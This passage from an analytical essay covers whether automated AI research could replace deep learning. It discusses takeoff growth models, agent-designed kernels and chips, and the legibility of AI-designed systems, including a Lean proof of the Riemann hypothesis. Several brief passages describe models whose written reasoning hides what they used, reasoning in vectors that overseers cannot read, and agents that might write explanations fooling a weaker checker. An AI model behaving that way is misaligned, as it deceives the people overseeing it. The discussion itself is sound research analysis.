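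The standard prediction methods also assume familiar designs. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) tested several of them on models ten times larger than its usual targets. The methods kept the same ranking, but one widely used method failed on a model that combines images and text because the method's rule for estimating compute didn't fit that model. More of these rules could fail under a new paradigm.

A new kind of system might also share no error measure with language models. Lourie and colleagues compared networks by how well they predict the same text, which can't be done with a system that doesn't predict text. Researchers would then have to compare performance on tasks, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks language models do no better than chance until they have had a lot of training compute. A small version of a promising system might therefore score the same as a system that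 will never work.

### Code and chips designed by agents

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents wrote GPU kernels that ran substantially faster than those in FlashInfer, a library for running language models. People redirected agents that got stuck and set rules against cheating, but wrote none of the kernel code. This result and AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for training Gemini suggest that a lack of expert programmers will be much less of an obstacle to unusual designs.

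But these were kernels for familiar calculations, and agents may find it harder to write efficient code for calculations with no good examples to learn from. In a capsule network, each round must also wait for the previous one to finish. An excellent kernel can make each round faster, for example by keeping the numbers on the chip between rounds, but it can't run the rounds at the same time. Some designs will stay slow until somebody builds different hardware.

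Agents have also begun to design chips. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor. In 12 hours, without human help, it produced a layout ready for manufacturing, with performance similar to an inexpensive Intel laptop chip from 2011. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reported that an improved agent had designed an AI chip in 80 hours. That chip runs a method for compressing the keys and values that a transformer stores, so it serves the existing paradigm.

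In 2020, Hooker estimated that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Agents could reduce the money and time spent on design. They could also program chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture, a task Hooker described as slow and painful. A group could then test an unusual design on suitable hardware without ordering a new chip, though it would run less efficiently than on a custom one.

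Mass production is harder to speed up. A chip factory cost about $7 billion in 2017, and manufacturing takes months however quickly an agent finishes the layout. According to Hooker, a chip makes economic sense only if people will use it for more than three years. Companies therefore build chips for methods that have already succeeded, but a new paradigm may need its own chip to succeed. Automated research makes prototypes cheaper but gives investors little reason to pay for mass production.

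The total supply of compute is also fixed in the short term, and forecasters disagree about how far extra researchers can make up for that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no further benefit once it has used all the available training compute. In that case, even an excellent design might need larger data centers before it could bring further gains.

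Larger data centers would also make some paradigms easier to find. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms give the example of a world where nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at the largest scale, and researchers could hardly miss it. Growth in compute may similarly reveal a successor to deep learning that performs worse in every test today.

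## How quantitative models of AI takeoff treat a change of paradigm

Several forecasters have tried to calculate how far automated researchers could make up for limited compute. Their models describe a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from helping with AI research to far surpassing people at it. Most of the models share one equation, which treats the quality of all AI software as a single number. In those models, a new paradigm can affect the forecast only by changing that number, its growth rate, or its upper limit.

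### The growth equation

Let A be software efficiency. If a company can train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute it once needed, A has risen tenfold. Let R be research input, such as the number of researchers. The economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation in 1995 that leads to this equation:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall speed. The parallelization exponent, λ, measures how much extra researchers add when they work side by side. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number multiplies the growth rate by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". The difficulty exponent, β, measures how much harder improvements are to find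 once researchers have made the easier ones. If β is 0.4, doubling A cuts the growth rate by about 24%.

With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, growth slows, so a company has to keep adding researchers to hold it steady. The ratio λ/β, which forecasters often call r, is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research input.

Automated researchers run on the software they improve. If A doubles, a company can run about twice as many of them on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A. The equation then becomes

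growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and each improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing. In this example, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months:

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
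| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

Either way, A ends up about 1,000 times higher. With β at 0.4, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years. That is impossible, so a forecaster who expects r to exceed 1 also has to assume an upper limit.

According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used limited data to produce central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues put r at roughly 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each about tripled every year. They multiply r by how much efficiency gains improve the models and by how much improved models contribute to research. By their rough estimates, this feedback is getting stronger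 but is not yet strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips.

These estimates of r are based on total efficiency growth, which includes the gains from past architecture changes. Gundlach and colleagues attributed more than 10 of nearly 12 doublings to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. If the same research effort had produced only the remaining doublings, r would have been about a sixth as large. A forecast that uses the historical r therefore implicitly assumes that inventions of this size will keep coming.

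### Research labor and compute

So far, research input has meant researchers alone, but they also need compute for experiments. A standard way to combine labor L and research compute K is

R = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labor can replace compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ × L^(1 − γ). Suppose γ is 0.5 and automation makes labor 100 times as plentiful while compute stays fixed. Research input then rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and just under twofold if σ is 0.5. In the last case, even unlimited labor could not more than double it.

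The condition for acceleration now depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r shrinks in proportion to labor's weight, so the 1.5 in the example falls to 0.75 and progress slows. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a negative β fairly implausible, because an explosion could then happen with human researchers alone.

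"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. This suggests that compute replaces labor easily, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

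Whitfill and Wu then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the models grew. Under this assumption, the same shift in spending suggests that labor can hardly replace experiments. The new estimate of substitutability was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

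The two estimates lead to opposite forecasts, and the data are too limited to show which is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the higher estimate fell to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1. They also assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training. If that ratio changed over time, the lower estimate could be badly wrong.

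Other forecasters choose a value in between. Kwa cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this rule, researchers who worked ten times as fast with the same compute would make progress about 3.5 times as fast.

All of this evidence comes from companies that were scaling up neural networks, so the historical σ is a poor guide to research on a different kind of design. σ might be much higher for a paradigm that researchers could develop on small machines, as Steven Byrnes expects of brain-like AI, and lower for one whose advantage appeared only at large scale.

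### New paradigms as part of a trend or a limit

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was one of the first formal models of takeoff. It starts with an estimate of the compute needed to train an AI that can do every task, and calculates how soon growth in spending, chips and software would meet that requirement. A new paradigm could lower the requirement or be one of many unspecified contributions to the software trend. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links a similar calculation to the wider economy and lets users change the requirement for full automation. Someone who expects a better paradigm can enter a lower figure, but can't use the model to check whether that expectation is reasonable.

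Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, compares how fast software improves with how fast the necessary research effort grows. Eth and Davidson conclude that software probably improves faster, which means r exceeds 1. If so, the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, using the same chips. This paper also counts new paradigms as part of the software trend.

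Eth and Davidson also examine two obstacles that they expect to slow progress, the limited compute for experiments and the months it can take to train each new generation of models. Training time could be a larger obstacle to a change of paradigm than their trend implies, because a new kind of model may not be able to reuse its predecessor's weights.

Davidson and Tom Houlden's model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, includes an upper limit on software efficiency. To estimate it, they interviewed people about how AI could become more efficient than the brain and by how much. A reviewer pointed out that "there could be further fundamental improvements", and they included these in the limit because leaving them out would have biased the estimate downwards. One of the two explained this in the comments and also conceded that the true uncertainty about the limit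 was "way bigger" than their simulations allowed.

A higher limit allows more progress but adds no time for inventing the methods that progress would require. In the example with β at 0.4, raising the limit from ten doublings to 12 makes the final software four times as efficient and adds less than six months. If deep learning could supply only the first ten doublings, researchers would need a new paradigm before the 11th, but the equation includes no delay for finding one.

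### The AI Futures Model and Kwa's simpler version

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released the more detailed AI Futures Model. It forecasts when AI will automate coding and then research taste, and how fast progress will be after that. Once AI does all the research, further acceleration depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. With Eli Lifland's middle settings it doesn't, and if better taste were the only source of acceleration, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, the doublings got faster.

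The model measures research taste as the value gained from each experiment. Taste includes choosing research directions, so a new paradigm could naturally enter the model there, but an agent that opened up a new field could get the same score as one that chose better component changes.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the model, doubts that AI systems must be able to keep learning after training or learn from less data before automation dramatically speeds up research. He expects paradigm shifts soon after that speedup. On this view, takeoff leads to a new paradigm but doesn't require one first. The group has since revised the model, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines.

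Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). If A again stands for software efficiency, Kwa's equation is

growth rate of A = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(−β)

L is human labor, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Humans do only the remaining tasks, so each gets twice as much labor when f is 50% and 100 times as much when f is 99%. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and compute. As software and compute improve, f rises along an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100%.

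Kwa's middle forecast is that AI research and development will reach 99% automation in 2032. In most simulations, software becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035. Kwa did not model research taste as a separate skill, and presents the model as a forecast of when automation will arrive, not of how fast progress will be afterwards.

New architectures come up only in Kwa's discussion of how the forecast might fail. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. A stall would mean slower growth in compute and labor, "no architectural breakthroughs", and companies finding nothing new worth spending on. The forecast's smooth curve therefore depends on some new ideas continuing to arrive.

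Continued progress need not require a new paradigm. Kwa notes that companies have already scaled up pre-training, learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and the compute a model uses while answering. One or two more ways to scale could be enough to keep progress going. All four are refinements by the definition used here, so more inventions of similar size could sustain the forecast.

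Kwa's equation also implies that if only people can invent paradigms, they would have 100 times as much labor for that task at 99% automation as before. This could make a new paradigm more likely even if the agents never went beyond refinement.

### When AI speeds up only some of the work

Cunningham and colleagues consider what happens if AI improves one kind of algorithm and not another. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of two processes that a system needs, and their costs add up, overall efficiency follows

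1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

As with Amdahl's law, the part that doesn't improve soon accounts for most of the resources used. If the two processes use equal resources at first and AI improves only A₂, the whole system can become at most twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the resulting temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures. They also think automated research might quickly raise benchmark scores while contributing little to "major breakthroughs" that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations. But a system optimizing only for a benchmark score might happen to find a highly efficient learning algorithm, which would lead to progress well beyond that benchmark.

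This addresses the question of paradigms more directly than a single trend does, because agents can be good at one kind of improvement and poor at another. It still doesn't estimate how likely the lucky discovery is.

### A trend with rare jumps

Kokotajlo has raised the possibility of giving new paradigms a certain chance per year of changing the slope of the trend. A simpler version gives them a chance of raising software efficiency all at once. Let s be the smooth yearly growth in the logarithm of A, p the average number of jumps per year, and J the factor by which a jump multiplies A. Then

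average yearly growth in ln A = s + p × ln J

Suppose that a jump makes software ten times as efficient, and compare two worlds in which A triples each year on average:

| | One jump in 500 years | One jump in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth per year | 2.99-fold | 2.67-fold |
| Average growth, including jumps | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Chance of a jump within a given year | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Chance of no jump in 14 years | 97% | 50% |

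A jump in any given year is about 24 times as likely in the second world, although average growth is the same in both. Perfect measurements would show the difference in smooth growth, between 2.67 and 2.99, but the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected vary far more, from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pre-training to tenfold for the whole of development.

The lack of a paradigm change since AlexNet in 2012 is also only weak evidence for the first world over the second. Fourteen years without one are about twice as likely in the first, so someone who had thought the two worlds equally probable should now favor the first by two to one.

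Automation adds another unknown, because more research could also make jumps more frequent. Suppose p is proportional to R^κ and research input rises 100-fold. If κ is 0.5, jumps become ten times as frequent, and the yearly chance rises to about 2% in the first world and 39% in the second. If κ is zero, because the agents only refine existing designs, the chances stay at 0.2% and 4.9%. Forecasters can't use λ in place of κ, because they estimate λ from the history of deep learning, which contains many refinements and no change of paradigm.

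Besides raising A once, a new paradigm could bring a fresh supply of easy improvements. The difficulty term A^(−β) reflects how many easy improvements researchers have already used up. With β at 0.8, software that has improved 1,000-fold grows about 250 times more slowly than it would if the same researchers were starting afresh. If a new paradigm removed that slowdown, progress could become extremely fast even where the smooth model predicts slowing progress. Byrnes expects something like this. But the new design would first have to overtake the old one, and neural networks took decades to do that.

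### Many designs with the same efficiency

Ten component changes that each make training 26% more efficient could together raise A tenfold, as could one new learning algorithm. The growth equation does not distinguish between these cases, so even with a perfect forecast of A, one could not infer whether the resulting system learned by gradient descent or stored its knowledge in weights.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two effects of better technology, which can produce more AI research from the same compute and shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do. A new paradigm might matter mainly for the second effect, for example by letting a system learn from a few examples. But a refined neural network could shrink that share too, so this distinction also concerns what a system can do rather than how it works.

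The models are more informative about when a new paradigm would be worth looking for. If r is well above 1, refining deep learning is so productive at first that agents have little reason to do anything else, but they approach its limits within a few years. If r is below 1, each further refinement takes longer, so a risky search for something different becomes more attractive long before deep learning reaches its limits. Either rapid takeoff or slow progress could therefore lead researchers to look for a successor, though neither guarantees that they would find one.

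## Whether AI-designed successors would be easier or harder to understand

To understand a successor to deep learning, people would have to understand both its design and what a system built to that design had learned. With today's networks, these are very different tasks. nanoGPT, the public program behind the NanoGPT speedrun, defines a language model in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more. A programmer can read it in an afternoon. The smallest GPT-2 model, which the program can reproduce, has 124 million learned weights, and reading the code doesn't reveal how the model uses those weights to finish a sentence.

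Both the design and the knowledge of an expert system were legible, but in a new paradigm only one of them might be. If an agent replaced backpropagation with a one-page learning rule, the design might be simpler than today's while the trained system stayed just as opaque. The brain-like algorithm that Steven Byrnes expects would probably combine a fairly simple learning rule with an enormous amount of learned knowledge. What an AI system has learned is usually more important than its design for predicting what it will do.

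### Thompson's circuit

A search that scores only performance will keep a confusing solution if it works slightly better than a clear one. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to wire part of a reprogrammable chip. The 100-cell circuit had to distinguish a 1,000-hertz tone from a 10,000-hertz one. Thompson gave it no clock, the regular pulse that engineers normally use to time a circuit. The search tested every candidate on the physical chip, and after a few thousand generations the circuit worked almost perfectly.

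Thompson then held cells at a constant value to find out which ones mattered. Most didn't. But the circuit got worse when he did this to a few cells that had no connection through which they could affect the output. It also got worse when he moved the same wiring to another part of the chip. The search had evidently exploited physical quirks of one piece of silicon, the kind of quirks engineers usually design around. Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained how loops in the circuit turned a small physical effect into a clean signal, but they couldn't identify the effect.

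The researchers knew every connection in the circuit, but even a complete description of its 100 cells wasn't enough to explain it. This is less worrying for research agents, because they write in programming languages that people invented, for chips that hide hardware quirks.

Training only for performance can also make a model's written explanations harder to understand. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), trained language models on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. Training a model to also convince a smaller checking model kept its solutions clearer, but accuracy rose only about half as much.

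### Reasoning without words

People can follow some of what a language model does because it writes out its reasoning. The "neuralese" described in *AI 2027* would replace this written reasoning with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tried the idea on GPT-2 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). At each step, their model used its last internal state as the next input, without first turning it into a word.

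On puzzles that require searching through chains of made-up facts, the model got 97.0% right when it reasoned in vectors, compared with 77.5% when it reasoned in words. On school arithmetic, vectors did worse, with 34.1% against 42.9%. Vectors probably helped with the search because they can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas choosing a word commits the model to one. The vectors were still partly readable, because the team could check which words the model would have written at that point, and some were sensible intermediate results.

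A model's written reasoning is already an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions that included hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it said so only 25% of the time. Reasoning in vectors instead of words, which is only an architecture change, would therefore remove a useful but unreliable source of evidence.

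### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. If he was right, a known formula estimates the number of primes up to any number x with an error not much larger than √x. There are 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the formula is off by about 38,000.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

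In Lean, every step of a proof must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. To know that a theorem is true, people need to read its statement and trust the kernel, but they don't need to read the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published a day after the proof, reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and that two separate tools had confirmed it proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several independently written checkers had also accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one. One checker verified the whole proof in under half an hour (Sutherland, *Verification files for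 the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Mathematicians know that the proof is correct, but they don't yet understand it. In *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Alpöge himself is still working to absorb the mathematics. Claude had also produced a version in ordinary prose, but Alpöge thought it was too unreadable to publish. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke, and that the real length was 60,000 pages.

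The 17 million lines make the problem look worse than it is, because a Lean proof has to include earlier results that a paper can cite. People had understood the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for decades, yet Claude's translation of it into Lean was 13 million lines long (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*).

Readers also worked out the overall plan of the new proof quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps 14 components, which together make up three steps:

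1. Arithmetic gives an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes.
2. Analysis shows that a zero on the wrong side of the line would break that bound.
3. A symmetry of the function then leaves the line as the only place for the zeros.

Mathematicians understand the last two steps well. The bound is harder because it depends on chains of about √x theta lifts, a construction from advanced number theory. When x is a million, a chain has about 1,000 lifts.

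Several people have since tried to make the proof more readable. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has written a guide with the help of three AI systems. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean code, and the shorter version passed the same kinds of checks. The most recent attempt is *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026).

| Date | Version | Length | Does it prove everything? |
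|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge's Lean proof | About 17 million lines | Yes |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 265 pages | No, the bound rests on 13 unproved hypotheses |
| 25 November | Sernau's Lean proof, readable edition | About 300,000 lines | Yes |
| 25 November | Sernau's Lean proof, compact edition | About 76,000 lines | Yes |
| 2 December | Holtz's derivation | Short | No, it doesn't derive the bound |

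By early December, mathematicians still had no complete account they could read from start to finish, and both human-readable attempts left the hardest step unproved. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas. But much of the original code was there because nobody had yet tried to remove it, and Claude and Sernau's team cut the code to less than a fiftieth of its original length in five days.

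The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people understanding, which would mean that the Lean code isn't one. Their definition fits what mathematicians want from their subject, but an engineer might settle for a guarantee that the result is correct. Readable work doesn't come with that guarantee. Torres notes that on the day Alpöge released his code, a 940-page human-written draft of a proof by Alessandro Masullo also appeared online, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

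### Turning networks into code

Sernau's rewrite suggests that AI-designed systems might become easier to understand because the machines that produce an opaque system can also work on explaining it. *Opening the AI Black Box*, by Eric Michaud and colleagues (2024), describes MIPS, a method that automates this for small recurrent networks by turning what a network has learned into a short Python program.

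One of their networks had learned to add two binary numbers digit by digit. To do this, it has to remember whether to carry a 1. MIPS looks at the network's internal states and finds that they fall into groups, which it labels with whole numbers, in this case 0 for no carry and 1 for a carry. It then lists which new state and output follow from each state and input, and searches for the simplest formulas that fit the list. If a and b are the current digits and c is the carry, the formulas amount to

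output = 1 if an odd number of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0

new c = 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0

MIPS arrived at this method, which schoolchildren learn, without being given it. MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 couldn't program when asked directly. Where it works, the code can replace the network without loss of accuracy.

But these networks were tiny, and a short program could solve each of their tasks. There may be no short program for recognizing sarcasm. A language model also stores a vast number of facts, so a faithful translation might run to millions of readable lines that nobody could understand as a whole. The Lean proof has the same problem. To rewrite its own weights as code, as it does in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 would need a method that works on networks many millions of times larger than those MIPS has handled.

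Checking the translation would also be harder. Sernau's team could delete millions of lines safely because the kernel would reject any version that no longer proved the theorem. A program that replaces part of a language model has no such test. Engineers could compare the program with the original part on many examples, but they might miss a rare difference.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. In an ordinary transformer, almost every unit connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated calculations. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all the weights to be zero during training, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in some models. They then removed everything a network didn't need for one task and studied what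 was left.

One task was to close quoted text in a Python program with the right mark, single or double. An early layer detects the opening mark and records which kind it is. A later attention step copies that information to the end of the text, and the network predicts the matching mark. People can follow this whole calculation, which uses only a handful of units. On average, the circuits Gao and colleagues found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

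Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in leading language models, while keeping the networks easy to understand. Part of the extra compute is due to hardware, since GPUs gain little when most of a matrix's entries are zeros scattered at random. A different chip could reduce that part.

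### Relying on proofs instead of understanding

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), propose that people shouldn't need to understand a powerful AI system. An AI would do the hard part, finding a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification. People would control the specification and a simple checker, which would confirm the proof before anyone ran the program. Computer scientists have used this idea, called proof-carrying code, since the 1990s.

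The Riemann proof is strong evidence that machines can now produce enormous proofs and that people can reasonably rely on them without understanding them. This plan also needs a correct specification, because a proof that a system follows the wrong one would be of little use. Experts agree on Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is only a few lines long. Engineers can write something similar for a rule such as "this program never reads another program's memory", but nobody knows how to state precisely that an AI system won't deceive or harm people.

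Proofs about software have also covered fairly small programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years. AI will greatly reduce the labor such proofs require. Verification also need not make software much slower, since seL4 runs about as fast as comparable unverified systems. But its developers designed seL4 so that they could prove things about it. An automated researcher would have to do the same for a successor system and give up any design whose behavior it could not prove.

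### The algorithms AI has already designed

The AI-designed learning methods that exist so far range from very clear to largely opaque. The Lion optimizer is only two lines long, but people did not at first understand what it does. Later in 2023, Lizhang Chen and colleagues showed in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* that Lion, combined with weight decay, minimizes error while keeping every weight within a fixed limit, although nobody had specified such a limit in the search that produced Lion.

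Google DeepMind's discovered reinforcement learning rule is harder to read because it is itself a neural network. Its makers found that some of the predictions it teaches agents to make rise shortly before a reward or a change in the agent's behavior. People can learn something from this about what the rule tracks, but far less than they could from a set of equations.

Researchers have gone further with learned optimizers, small networks that replace a rule like Adam. *Reverse Engineering Learned Optimizers Reveals Known and Novel Mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan et al., 2020) examines the internal states of several learned optimizers trained on simple problems. Each gradient's effect on the state faded at a steady rate, as it does with Muon's momentum. The optimizers had also learned to limit the effect of unusually large gradients and to change their step size during training. Most of these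 mechanisms were familiar, but some of the ways the optimizers adjusted their step size were new.

This is encouraging, because the learned optimizers could have relied on techniques that researchers had no concepts for, but they mostly used familiar ones. However, they were small and trained on simple problems, where familiar techniques may be the best available. All these methods are also for training ordinary neural networks, so researchers could understand Lion perfectly and still not know what a language model trained with it has learned.

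### What legibility is worth to a designer

Companies already put some effort into making their systems understandable, because engineers fix and improve a system more easily when they understand it. Research agents would also benefit from understanding the system, but they may not need it in a form that people can read. An agent that can work with 17 million lines of code has much less use for a short explanation than people do.

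Sparse networks take so much more compute to train that almost no company would adopt them unless its competitors did too. If training efficiency triples every year, as Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimate, needing 100 times as much compute sets a company back about four years, and needing 1,000 times as much sets it back about six. Needing 10% more would set it back about a month, which customers, insurers or regulators might be able to make companies accept. Aviation regulators already require manufacturers to show that flight software meets its requirements, even though this makes it much more expensive. Research that reduces the compute needed for legible systems could therefore matter more than persuading companies to accept the present amount.

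People could also include legibility in the score that research agents try to raise. Program length would be a poor measure, since the readable version of Sernau's two editions is about four times as long as the compact one. A better measure would be how well someone can predict a system's behavior in new cases after studying it for a fixed time. Testing thousands of designs this way would take too much human time, so a weaker AI model would probably have to replace the person, as in Kirchner's experiment. The agents might then learn to write explanations that convince the weaker model without being true.

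A new paradigm would at first make AI-designed successors harder to understand in some ways. Researchers have spent years building tools for looking inside transformers, and many of those tools would not work on a system without layers or attention. Unless the agents developed new tools along with the new design, people would understand an early successor less well than the networks it replaced, even if its design was simpler.

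## How much automation a change of paradigm would need

A change of paradigm doesn't need any automation. People replaced expert systems with neural networks without it, and a person might still find the successor to deep learning. It is harder to say how much of the research people would have to automate before machines could make such a change without anyone directing them towards it.

Research decisions range from how to run one experiment to which chips to build, and they form a rough ladder:

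| What machines do | Obstacle this removes | Obstacle it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Carry out experiments that people specify | Too few people to program and tune unfamiliar designs | People have to think of the design |
| 2. Improve a measure that people have fixed | Reliance on people for each new idea | The search drops designs with poor early scores |
| 3. Choose questions and measures | Benchmarks that favor deep learning | Somebody else controls the compute |
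| 4. Run research programs and allocate compute | Early cancellation, and trials too small to reveal an advantage at scale | Chips and data that suit gradient training |
| 5. Redesign chips and data as well | A poor fit between a new design and its tools | Slow factories, slow real-world data, and the possibility that no better paradigm exists |

Some learning rules change each weight using only the activity of the two units it connects. If people specify such a rule, agents can program it and try hundreds of settings, which gives it a fairer trial than a small human group could. Agents given only a score to improve can invent their own rules, but a search that starts from deep learning will probably drop them all because backpropagation scores higher from the start.

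Agents that chose their own metrics could test whether error falls faster with network size under the new learning rule than under backpropagation. The test would require increasingly large training runs, which someone would have to pay for unless the agents controlled the compute. The rule might still run badly on GPUs, in which case the agents would need to be able to order a different chip.

The order isn't strict. For example, an agent has already laid out a processor from a 219-word description, although people decided what to build. People can also do the work of any rung themselves and leave the rest to machines.

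### The Chinese roadmap and OpenAI's plan

In September 2026, 35 researchers in China published their own ladder in a paper about "the last AI built by humans". According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the ladder sorts self-improving systems into five levels. People largely lead development at the lower levels, while systems at the higher levels increasingly find their own weaknesses. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, says the range runs from executing improvements to improving the improvement process itself.

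This roadmap measures how independently a system improves something, not how deeply it changes the design. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* places its own system on the first three of the five levels, although that system improves skills stored outside the model and leaves the model unchanged.

Reaching the top level wouldn't guarantee a new paradigm either. An agent could rewrite its own search procedure and then find better optimizers twice as fast, but still produce only component changes.

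The top level is not necessary either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses φ for the process by which a system improves, so φₜ₊₁ = φₜ means that the process stays the same however much the system learns. AutoML-Zero's search procedure was fixed in this sense, yet it started with empty programs and found backpropagation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also distinguishes a system's autonomy from the strength of the evidence that it improves. A company could truthfully report that its agents work almost alone without having shown that their changes improved later research.

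OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is the first rung, and OpenAI considers its goal of building such a system met. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would presumably have to reach at least the third rung.

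But OpenAI says the purpose of that researcher is "progress on deep learning and alignment", under human supervision. It could reach a high level of automation and still spend its time refining deep learning, because that is what the company asked for.

### Where AI research stood in late 2026

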